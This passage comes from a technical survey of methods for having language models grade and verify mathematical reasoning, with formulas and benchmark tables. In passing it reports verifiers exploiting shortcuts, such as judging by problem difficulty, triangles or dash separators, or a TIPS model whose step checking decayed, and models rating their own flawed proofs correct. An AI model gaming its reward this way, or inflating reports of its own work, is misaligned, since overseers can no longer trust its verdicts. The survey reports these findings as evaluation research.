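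No model reached 0.70, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference and invented content instead.

Their own grading method, MABGrader, starts from the idea that a proposed grade is easier to assess than a blank one. The model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. The same model then acts as a referee and rates how fair a justified grade is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the method converts to 0 to 1. After rating every grade once, it chooses which grade to rate next by the largest value of

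average rating so far + c√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round, n is how often it has already rated that grade, and c is 0.25. The first term favours grades that have done well, and the second favours grades with few ratings. This is a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. It spends few ratings on implausible grades and more on close contenders.

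The table gives kappa for four models that had the reference solution and marking scheme. The first two columns use the same grading prompt.

| Model | One grading | Most common of 16 grades | MABGrader, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

With only 48 solutions, a difference of a few hundredths means little, but the gains for Gemini and Qwen are large. Much of the improvement came from correcting marks that were too high. When each solution was given the most common of 16 grades, every model except DeepSeek's marked too high, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average. With MABGrader, Kimi's and Gemini's marks were less than half a point too high, though Qwen's became about a point too low. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme,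 so it can't grade a proof of something new.

### Using the probabilities behind a score

A judge that returns whole-number scores often gives two solutions the same one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid most of these ties by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score:

R = p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 2 + … + p_G × G,

where p_g is the probability of score g and G is the highest score. Suppose a judge gives one solution a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. If the judge reports only the likeliest score, both get 4. The expected scores are 4.4 and 3.9.

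Kwok and colleagues tested this mainly on records of AI agents carrying out command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of records, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed one. With whole-number scores, 26.7% of pairs were tied. With expected scores, none were tied, and the successful attempt scored higher in 74.7% of pairs, about as often as when the researchers averaged 16 whole-number scores.

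Expected scores can break a tie in favor of the wrong attempt. On one pair that the researchers scored 100 times, the whole-number judge scored the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With expected scores on the same five-point scale, the successful attempt scored higher 69 times and the failed one 31 times. A 20-point scale improved this to 77 and 23. Settling the original ties by coin flip would have made the judge right about 56 times, so the probabilities behind the expected scores contained useful information.

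Averaging 16 expected scores raised accuracy across the pairs from 74.7% to 77.5%. It also helped to ask separately whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output was right and whether its logs showed errors. Each of these three criteria alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and together they gave 78.3%.

The method ranks solutions, so judging a single chain still requires choosing a cutoff. It works most directly with models whose providers reveal token probabilities, though Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround for the others. For mathematical reasoning, they tested the scores only as an extra reward in training. With that reward, a model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps.

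### Voting over repeated judgments

A developer can run the judge several times on the same chain and average the scores. If the judge gives accept-or-reject verdicts instead, the developer can count them as votes. A majority rule accepts the chain if more than half of the runs accept it, a unanimous rule requires all of them to accept it, and a threshold rule requires a minimum number set by the developer.

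Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a sound chain in 10% of runs and detects the flaw in a flawed chain in 30% of runs. Over eight independent runs, the rules give these results.

| Rule | Sound chains accepted | Flawed chains accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 70% |
| Majority (at least 5 of 8) | 99% | 81% |
| Threshold (at least 7 of 8) | 81% | 26% |
| Unanimous (8 of 8) | 43% | 6% |

The majority rule accepts more flawed chains than a single run does, because each run is more likely to miss the flaw than to notice it. Requiring all eight runs to accept a chain catches nearly all the flawed ones, but if each run accepts a sound chain with probability 0.9, all eight accept it with probability only 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

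Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the same contrast on olympiad proofs. Majority voting barely changed the results, but they kept improving with more runs when a proof was rejected if any run found a flaw. The best version of this method also examines the proof in smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini on 300 proofs, this version raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

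Some of those apparent false rejections were the graders' mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine, a minor error in another nine and no real error in two. A small Qwen model's objections were baseless in 18 of 20 cases. A strict rule is therefore much safer with a judge whose objections are usually sound.

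The figures in the table assume independent runs, but real runs share errors. Suppose the judge never detects the flaw in half of the flawed chains, and detects it in 60% of runs on the other half. A single run still catches 30% overall. But if all eight runs must accept a chain, just over 50% of flawed chains pass instead of 6%, because repeated runs don't catch flaws the judge always misses. If its false rejections remain independent, only 43% of sound chains pass, so a flawed chain is more likely to pass than a sound one. If the judge instead rejects the same sound chains every time, requiring unanimity rejects few additional sound chains. The only way to find out which case applies is to test repeated runs on labelled chains.

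Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. The right answers were the majority views of 100 people on sentences that often divided them, so the numbers may not carry over to proofs. But Mahdavi and colleagues also found that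 averaging the scores of different judges seldom beat the best single judge at picking the soundest of eight proofs.

Naik and colleagues make the votes less alike by varying the prompt. Their final method makes 12 calls to one model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and seven use prompts for specific checks, such as whether every theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem requires. The method accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. An automated search chose the prompts and the threshold, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

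On ProofBench, this raised the smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The model was then more accurate than both frontier models, which each made one call per proof. Twelve calls with its best single prompt did worse, even with the most favourable threshold, and merging the 12 prompts into one was little better than using the ordinary prompt.

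The ensemble did not entirely fix the small models' main weakness, which is accepting flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B still accepted 14% of them with all 12 calls, while a single call to GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%.

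## Verifiers trained to reason before they rule

Like a prompted judge, a generative verifier writes a critique of a solution and then gives a verdict, but it is trained for the task.

### Reading a score from the word "Yes"

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what a written critique can add. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of her time went on editing. A solution correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%, when the right answer is 20%. A discriminative reward model scored this solution at 0.84. The generative verifier redid the step in hours and scored the solution at 0.25.

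In the simplest version of this verifier, called GenRM, the model writes no critique. It reads the question x, the solution y and the prompt "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

r = p(Yes | x, y).

The full version first samples a critique v and then reads off the same probability:

r = p(Yes | x, y, v).

Training uses the same objective as ordinary language modelling. The loss is

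L = L_verify + λ L_solve,

where L_verify is the negative log probability of the critiques and verdicts in the training data, L_solve is the same quantity for correct solutions, and λ sets the balance. Practice at solving problems made the model a better verifier, although too much of it had the opposite effect.

A single critique may contain a slip, so GenRM samples K critiques and averages their scores:

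r = (1/K) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K),

where p_i is the probability of "Yes" after critique i. Suppose each critique has a 60% chance of noticing a certain flaw, and "Yes" gets a probability near 0 if it does and near 1 if it doesn't. One critique then passes the flawed solution 40% of the time. With 32 independent critiques, the number used in most of the paper's tests, the average exceeds 0.5 only about 9% of the time. A discriminative model can't use extra computation this way, since it returns the same number on every run. Like repeated votes, averaging doesn't help with a flaw that nearly every critique misses.

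For mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques using reference solutions, and the researchers kept the critiques with correct verdicts. The references mattered because random guessing gets half the verdicts right, so filtering by verdict alone would keep many bad critiques. GenRM was not given the references, so it learned to verify solutions without them.

The verifiers were Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, trained on grade-school problems. Best-of-N selection with the largest verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, GenRM did as well with 5 solutions as a discriminative model with 32. The version without a critique was about as good as a discriminative model, so most of the gain came from the critique. GenRM also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro used as a prompted judge, even though Gemini had generated GenRM's training data.

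### ThinkPRM: a thousand critiques

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested several models that already reason at length as verifiers, without training them for the task, and found three problems. Changing a few words of the prompt moved the F1 score by up to 3 to 4 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Many responses contained no usable verdict, sometimes because the model had solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution. Others repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. With one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate critiques were typically under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000.

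A small amount of training fixed most of this. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept a critique only if it had the right format, was not too long and agreed with the human label on every step. They then trained the verifier, ThinkPRM, on a thousand of these critiques, which covered about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, it scored up to 8 points higher than a discriminative model built from the same base and trained on all 712,000 labels. Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it also led by 8 points when choosing among answers to physics questions and by 4.5 points when choosing among programs.

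The models had a good deal of help beyond the 8,000 labels. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, and the base models had already learned to reason from a larger model. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points, probably in large part because it learned to give readable verdicts at all.

The step labels were still important. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered critiques by the final verdict alone, they kept 128,000 instead of 65,000, but the verifier trained on them was substantially worse. Chain A shows one way this can happen. A critique that approves the cancelled sixes in A2 ends with the right verdict on the answer, 1/4, so it passes a filter that checks only the final verdict, while a filter that uses human step labels removes it.

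ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor estimates of confidence. Once it has marked one step as wrong, it is also more likely to mark later steps wrong, so after rejecting B1 it might reject B2, which follows from B1. A developer can give it more time by sampling several critiques or by adding "Let's verify again" to a finished one. The two methods work about equally well for the same number of tokens, though separate critiques do slightly better in some cases.

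### Heimdall: reinforcement learning on verdicts

GenRM and ThinkPRM learn by imitating critiques that another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own critiques and receives a reward when its verdict is right, so nobody has to supply good examples. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) uses the simplest such reward, 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its verifier decides only whether a solution's final answer is correct, so it should pass Chain A.

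The choice of training problems was critical. If the sampled solutions to a problem are all wrong or all right, a verifier can earn the reward by recognising whether the problem is hard or easy, without reading the solution. Shi and Jin removed both kinds of problem, and accuracy improved markedly.

During training, Heimdall's accuracy in judging solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5% as its critiques grew longer. A majority vote over 64 critiques raised this to 97.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 80.9%. Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep, so the 2025 problems are the fairer test. On the 2025 problems, Heimdall reached about 96% with voting, while o1-mini reached 75.3% without it.

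Heimdall can also select answers. Suppose a solver writes N solutions and Heimdall checks each one M times. The method groups solutions by their answer and picks the answer a with the largest value of

r(a) − α ln(NM) / (N_a M + 1),

where r(a) is the share of checks that the answer passed, N_a is the number of solutions that gave it, and α is 0.1. The subtracted term penalises answers with few checks behind them. Shi and Jin call this Pessimistic Verification, a name Huang and colleagues later used for rejecting a proof if any run finds a flaw.

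For example, suppose 10 of 16 solutions give one answer and a single solution gives another. With one check per solution, the common answer passes 9 of its 10 checks and the rare one passes its only check. The common answer wins with a value of 0.87, against 0.86 for the rare one. With 16 checks per solution and the same pass rates, the values are 0.90 and 0.97, so the rare answer wins because the verifier has confirmed it repeatedly.

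On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter solver averaged 54.2% on single attempts and levelled off at 70% with majority voting. With 256 solutions per problem, each checked 64 times by Heimdall, the selection rule reached 83.3%, using 16,640 model responses per problem. At least one of the 256 solutions was right for 93.3% of the problems, so selection with Heimdall missed an available right answer on three of them.

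Training on answers may also help a model check arguments. Shi and Jin changed the prompt to ask whether every step was correct and gave Heimdall ten olympiad proofs. It accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. One rejected proof reached a true conclusion through a false claim about how votes move around a circle of players. The sample was very small and included no geometry.

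Mahdavi and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained the Qwen model from their prompt comparison directly on human verdicts about proofs, using the moderately strict prompt. Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. But for solutions with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the model mainly learned to be stricter and to spot faults of style, such as missing justifications. Their figures support this, because the untrained model with the strict prompt did about as well on proofs, with an F1 of 69.3 against the trained model's 68.8. Training also made the model less sensitive to the choice between the moderately strict and strict prompts.

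The training data also contained shortcuts. One simple rule judged the graded proofs with 65% accuracy, better than GPT-4.1. It marked a proof wrong if the problem mentioned a triangle, and otherwise marked it right only if the proof contained a line of three dashes. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used the dashes to separate sections. Venktesh and colleagues also warn that verifiers trained on critiques can pick up spurious correlations.

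### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the critique

Rewarding a verifier only for its verdict doesn't prevent it from writing a fluent but wrong critique. Suppose it rejects Chain B because "x = 3 does not satisfy the equation". The rejection is correct because the chain misses x = 0, but x = 3 does satisfy the equation. The verifier would still receive the full reward, and anyone who used its critique to repair the solution would look in the wrong place.

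Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, address this problem with a second verifier. The first one reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. If s is the score that mathematicians gave the proof and s′ is the verifier's, the basic reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

The second verifier, or meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques to train it. It gives a critique 0 if all the reported faults are spurious and 0.5 if some are. A critique gets 1 if every reported fault is real and its wording and score are also accurate. The first verifier's reward then becomes

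R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, the spurious objection to Chain B now earns nothing.

With this reward, the average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the first verifier for getting high ratings from it. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

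The meta-verifier also guards against false rejections but not missed faults. It is instructed to treat a critique that reports no faults as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. In training, R_score penalises missed faults, but for a new proof without a human score, the only protection against them is to run the first verifier many times.

Shao and colleagues combine the two checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier examines those that report faults. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are dropped. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed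 well with expert judgment.

They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which must be accurate and well founded. If the proof is worthless, the model can still earn 0.24 for a self-assessment that identifies it as such, but it earns nothing for one that rates the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

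For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, writing a critique each time. It uses the critiques to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Requiring a proof to pass every check works only if the verifier almost never reports faults that aren't there. Even if each check wrongly rejected only 1% of sound proofs, independently of the others, about half of all sound proofs would fail at least one check.

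Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. This shows that the checks were useful in the search, but it doesn't measure how often they would accept incorrect proofs from other models.

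### TIPS: step checking from outcome rewards

ThinkPRM needed step labels to filter its critiques. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that doesn't need them. A model writes a critique, labels every step and predicts whether the final outcome is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The model's step labels don't affect the reward, but the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces the whole response, including careful checking of steps if that leads to better predictions.

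TIPS used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench, as Fan and colleagues report it.

| Verifier | Step or outcome labels used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | Human step labels, to filter critiques | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | None | 63.8 |
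| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scores only) | Rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

The thinking model's gain of 25 points is large for so little data. An ablation suggests that the gain depends on writing a critique. Training raised the Instruct model's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote a critique, but by only 0.7 points when it gave only labels.

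Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, Z the critique, R the model's internal representation before it starts writing, and P_e its error rate on outcomes. They prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the critique carries about the step labels. The terms on the right are the model's initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If these are 1, 0.47 (a 10% error rate) and 0.1 bits, the critique carries at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

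This result is weaker than it may seem. When wrong answers come from wrong steps, just stating "this answer is wrong" gives information about the steps, because it implies that at least one is faulty. A critique could therefore satisfy the bound without locating the error, so the measured scores are better evidence for TIPS than the theorem is.

The bound helps explain where the method works less well. In tasks where an AI agent searches or uses tools, a run can fail because of something the agent didn't do, so the outcome depends less directly on the steps it took. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS raised the share of first errors found by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. TIPS can also fail on mathematics. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its step checking peaked early and then declined, probably because it had learned a shortcut. Fan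 and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter.

Better step checking also did little to improve the choice of answers. In best-of-eight selection, the thinking model reached 72.8% as a prompted judge and 73.3% after TIPS. Majority voting reached 67.8%, and at least one of the eight solutions was right in 78.1% of cases.

### More solutions or more checks?

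The critiques in these systems are often longer than the solutions they assess, and a developer could spend the same computation on sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of solutions, as in the GenRM results, hide this cost. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, therefore compared the two at equal cost. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques per solution and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution, the cost is proportional to

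C = S(1 + λV).

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions and a version of it trained in the GenRM style checked them. Each check was counted as twice the compute of a solution (λ = 2), so writing 4 solutions and checking each 32 times takes as much compute as sampling 260 solutions and voting.

On 128 MATH problems, voting was better when computation was limited. Verification needed 8 times as much computation to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so it made sense to use computation for critiques only beyond that point. The pattern was the same for other models and for science questions, although the point at which verification matched voting varied. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, verification needed 4 times the computation to match voting on the 2025 AIME and 16 times to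 beat it by 2.5%.

Verification helps most on hard problems, where the right answer may be in the minority. It outperformed voting by up to 30% in relative terms on the hardest MATH problems. On the 2024 AIME, it almost doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times as much computation. Better verifiers need less computation, and the trained one needed up to 16 times less than the same model with only a prompt.

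A developer who decides to verify must still divide the compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer would sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. Shi and Jin also found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks, because a verifier can't select a correct answer that the solver hasn't produced.

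These comparisons apply to problems with short answers. Two correct proofs may share nothing that a program could match to count votes, so a developer who wants the best of several proofs needs some kind of verifier, however much computation is available. One option is to score each proof separately, and another is a tournament in which the model compares proofs two at a time. For 16 proofs, a knockout takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120 and is more accurate. Mahdavi and colleagues tested scoring and tournaments with up to millions of tokens and found that combining the two made the best use of the computation.

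## Splitting a chain into claims and premises

A verifier that reads a whole chain at once has to work out which earlier lines each step relies on and judge whether the step is right. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much harder this gets as the chain grows. Their test uses triangles of numbers, built by adding neighbouring numbers in each row to make the next, until one number is left. Starting from 2 numbers takes one addition, and starting from 8 takes 28. About half of the triangles contained one wrong digit, and the verifier had to find the first wrong sum. When Qwen2.5-72B read the whole calculation in one call, its F1 fell from 99.6 with 2 starting numbers to 49.5 with 8. When it checked one addition per call and saw only the two numbers to be added, its F1 stayed at about 98.

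Additions are easy to separate because each one includes the numbers it adds. Most reasoning chains don't state what each step depends on, so a method of this kind must first find each step's premises.

### From a chain to a graph

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify it and contains nothing unnecessary. Here is a five-line proof that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd, with the premises of each line.

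| Line | Statement | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. | n is odd (given) |
| 2 | n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). | Line 1 |
| 3 | One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even. | Line 1 |
| 4 | k(k + 1) = 2m for some whole number m. | Line 3 |
| 5 | n² − 1 = 8m, so 8 divides n² − 1. | Lines 2 and 4 |

Drawing an arrow from each premise to the lines that use it turns the proof into a directed acyclic graph. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its start. Such a path would be a circular argument. The verifier can check the lines in any order that puts each line after its premises, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. To check line 5, it needs only lines 2 and 4.

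The graph also shows how far an error spreads. Suppose line 3 said that 4 divides k(k + 1), which is false for k = 1. Lines 4 and 5 would become k(k + 1) = 4m and n² − 1 = 16m. Both follow from their premises but depend on the false line 3. Line 2 is unaffected. Mukherjee and colleagues call steps like lines 4 and 5 accumulation errors. C3, the correct sum based on Einstein's false age, is another example.

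Listing premises also helps with Chain B, where dividing by x requires the premise that x is not zero, and neither the question nor any step supplies it. It helps less with Chain A, because the premise of A2 (that there are two sixes) is true, and the verifier still has to notice that it doesn't justify the cancellation.

### Getting the premises from a model

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) has the model state its premises as it writes. In the paper's format, Natural Program, GPT-3.5 numbers the facts in the question and then labels each step with the numbers of the statements it uses, as in "#4 (by #2)". The same model then checks each step, given only the statements that step cites, and a chain passes if all its steps pass.

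Ling and colleagues tested this on six tasks, with equal numbers of sound and flawed chains. When the model read whole chains, it accepted 97% of the sound ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 52%. With Natural Program, it accepted 85% of the sound chains and caught 54% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Part of this difference could come from the new format, so it is better to compare two checks that both use Natural Program steps. Accuracy was 57% when the model saw all earlier statements and 69% when it saw only the cited ones. Both checks included a worked example in the prompt. Without one, accuracy with only the cited statements fell to 53%.

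The verifier can reject a correct step if the step cites the wrong premises. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly subtracted to get 0.46 but cited only the second fact, so the verifier rejected the step. Such rejections help explain why filtering chains with the verifier slightly lowered the accuracy of final answers. The verifier also misses misreadings of the question. When asked how many pennies a girl had, the model converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies. The verifier accepted this step, although the question was about penny coins and not the value of her quarters.

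Mukherjee and colleagues instead find the premises after the chain is written, so their method, PARC, works on chains in any format. A model reads the chain up to a step and lists the step's premises. Missing a premise does more harm than listing an extra one, and Llama 3.1 70B found more than 96% of the premises in each of four sets of mathematics problems. The model then checks the step's calculation on its own and its logic against the premises. Finally, a simple program follows the arrows and marks accumulation errors. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B classified steps correctly in GSM8K chains with wrong answers.

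| Type of step | All earlier steps in view | Only the premises in view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The largest gain is on accumulation errors, which the program can mark automatically once the model has found the error they depend on. A user who only wants to find the first error therefore gains less than the average. Small models may not gain at all, as Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on MATH fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Mukherjee and colleagues inspected 71 of them and found problems with five of the error labels.

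### How much context to show

Fang and colleagues consider premise extraction too fragile for ordinary prose. Their method, GoV, can check single statements against minimal premises, as it does for the number triangles, or larger blocks with more context. For prose, it checks one paragraph at a time, shows the verifier the paragraphs that have already passed, and stops at the first failure. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-72B.

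| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 |
| PARC | 74.1 | 66.5 | No result |
| GoV, by paragraph | 80.3 | 75.2 | 62.2 |

In this test, GoV's graph is a straight line because each paragraph may use all the earlier ones. The verifier still receives irrelevant premises, so the gain over reading the whole chain at once must come from judging one paragraph at a time.

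A later comparison suggests that PARC did worse because it rejected more sound chains. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, ran both methods on the GSM8K problems with the same Qwen model. PARC found the first error in 68.6% of flawed chains and GoV in 71.0%, but PARC accepted only 75.1% of sound chains, while GoV accepted 97.4%. A missed premise would have this effect, because it makes a sound step look unsupported. On medical chains, neither method was consistently better.

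### Pseudo-Formalization

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to olympiad and research proofs. Full formalization, in a language such as Lean, makes every part of a proof precise and separately checkable, but formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics. A pseudo-formal proof has a similar structure but is written in ordinary mathematical language, so it can cite any published result.

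The unit is a module (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c a conclusion and π a proof of c. A dependency graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others. A separate structure records the inheritance of assumptions. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", the lemmas in it can use S without introducing it again. The premises available to module i are

P_i together with P_j for every module j from which i inherits, directly or through other modules.

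Each module inherits directly from at most one other, so it can't receive conflicting assumptions from two parents. In the five-line proof, lines 3 and 4 could form a lemma with the premise "k is a whole number" and the conclusion "k(k + 1) = 2m for some whole number m". The lemma needs no assumption about n, but when the main proof uses it, the verifier has to confirm that k is a whole number there.

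Checking a proof takes four stages, all carried out by the same language model without extra training:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the proof as a theorem, propositions and lemmas. Further calls compare the parts with the original, and the model tries again if any part differs in meaning.
2. **Block verification.** One call per module checks whether π proves c. It takes the conclusions of other modules as true but checks that their premises hold where the proof uses them.
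3. **Calibration.** Another call reads the original proof, the rewrite and the reported faults. It discards faults that are harmless or that only the rewrite contains, and locates the others in the original.
4. **Aggregation.** The procedure runs k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, a proposition showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. The proof of a later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewrite put the proposition's exact statement next to the lemma's proof, and the block verifier found the error.

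### What the context-length theorem shows

Barkallah and colleagues prove a theorem about proofs whose modules are short. Let L be the maximum length of a module's premises, conclusion and proof, and D the maximum number of levels of inheritance. Then one call per module is enough to carry out the block checks, and each call needs a context of at most

c · L(L + D + 1),

where c depends only on the checking procedure. A module inherits from at most D others, and its proof can name at most L others because each name takes at least one character. The number of modules does not appear in the bound, so a proof ten times as long needs ten times as many calls, but they need not be longer.

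The theorem doesn't show that a given proof can be cut into short modules, or that a model will cut it correctly. It also assumes a procedure that can check any module in time proportional to its length, and proves only that some transformer network could run it. Experiments are needed to tell whether an actual model judges short modules more accurately. The bound is also loose. With L = 2,000 characters and D = 3, it allows about 4 million times c characters. More useful evidence comes from the experiments on Hard2Verify, a test set of AI-written solutions to competition problems, where the average length of a block check did not grow with the length of the proof.

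### Results on competition and research proofs

The researchers compared Pseudo-Formalization with an ordinary LLM judge on Hard2Verify's 200 proofs, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. With eight runs, both found around 90% of the faulty steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It had the better trade-off between precision and recall for individual steps. When judging whole proofs, it caught more of the flawed ones but was not always more precise.

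For research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 papers whose authors later corrected an error and named the lemma or theorem affected. The verifier reads the uncorrected version. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, though Pseudo-Formalization found more of them and raised fewer other objections. Some of these objections may be correct, since the authors may not have found or mentioned every error. But the benchmark counts an error as found if the verifier names the right place, even if its reason is wrong.

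FirstProofGradingBench addresses this by requiring the right reason for rejecting a proof. It contains 16 AI-written proofs of research problems from the First Proof project, in which expert referees described 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their precision was nearly the same (77% and 76%). Only three of the proofs are correct, so the test provides very little evidence about how often either method rejects a sound proof.

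Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method on Hard2Verify to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the rewrite with the original | Slightly worse, about a quarter cheaper |
| One call judges the whole rewrite | Worse than the full method, better than the ordinary judge |
| Calibration accepts every reported fault | Worse than the ordinary judge |
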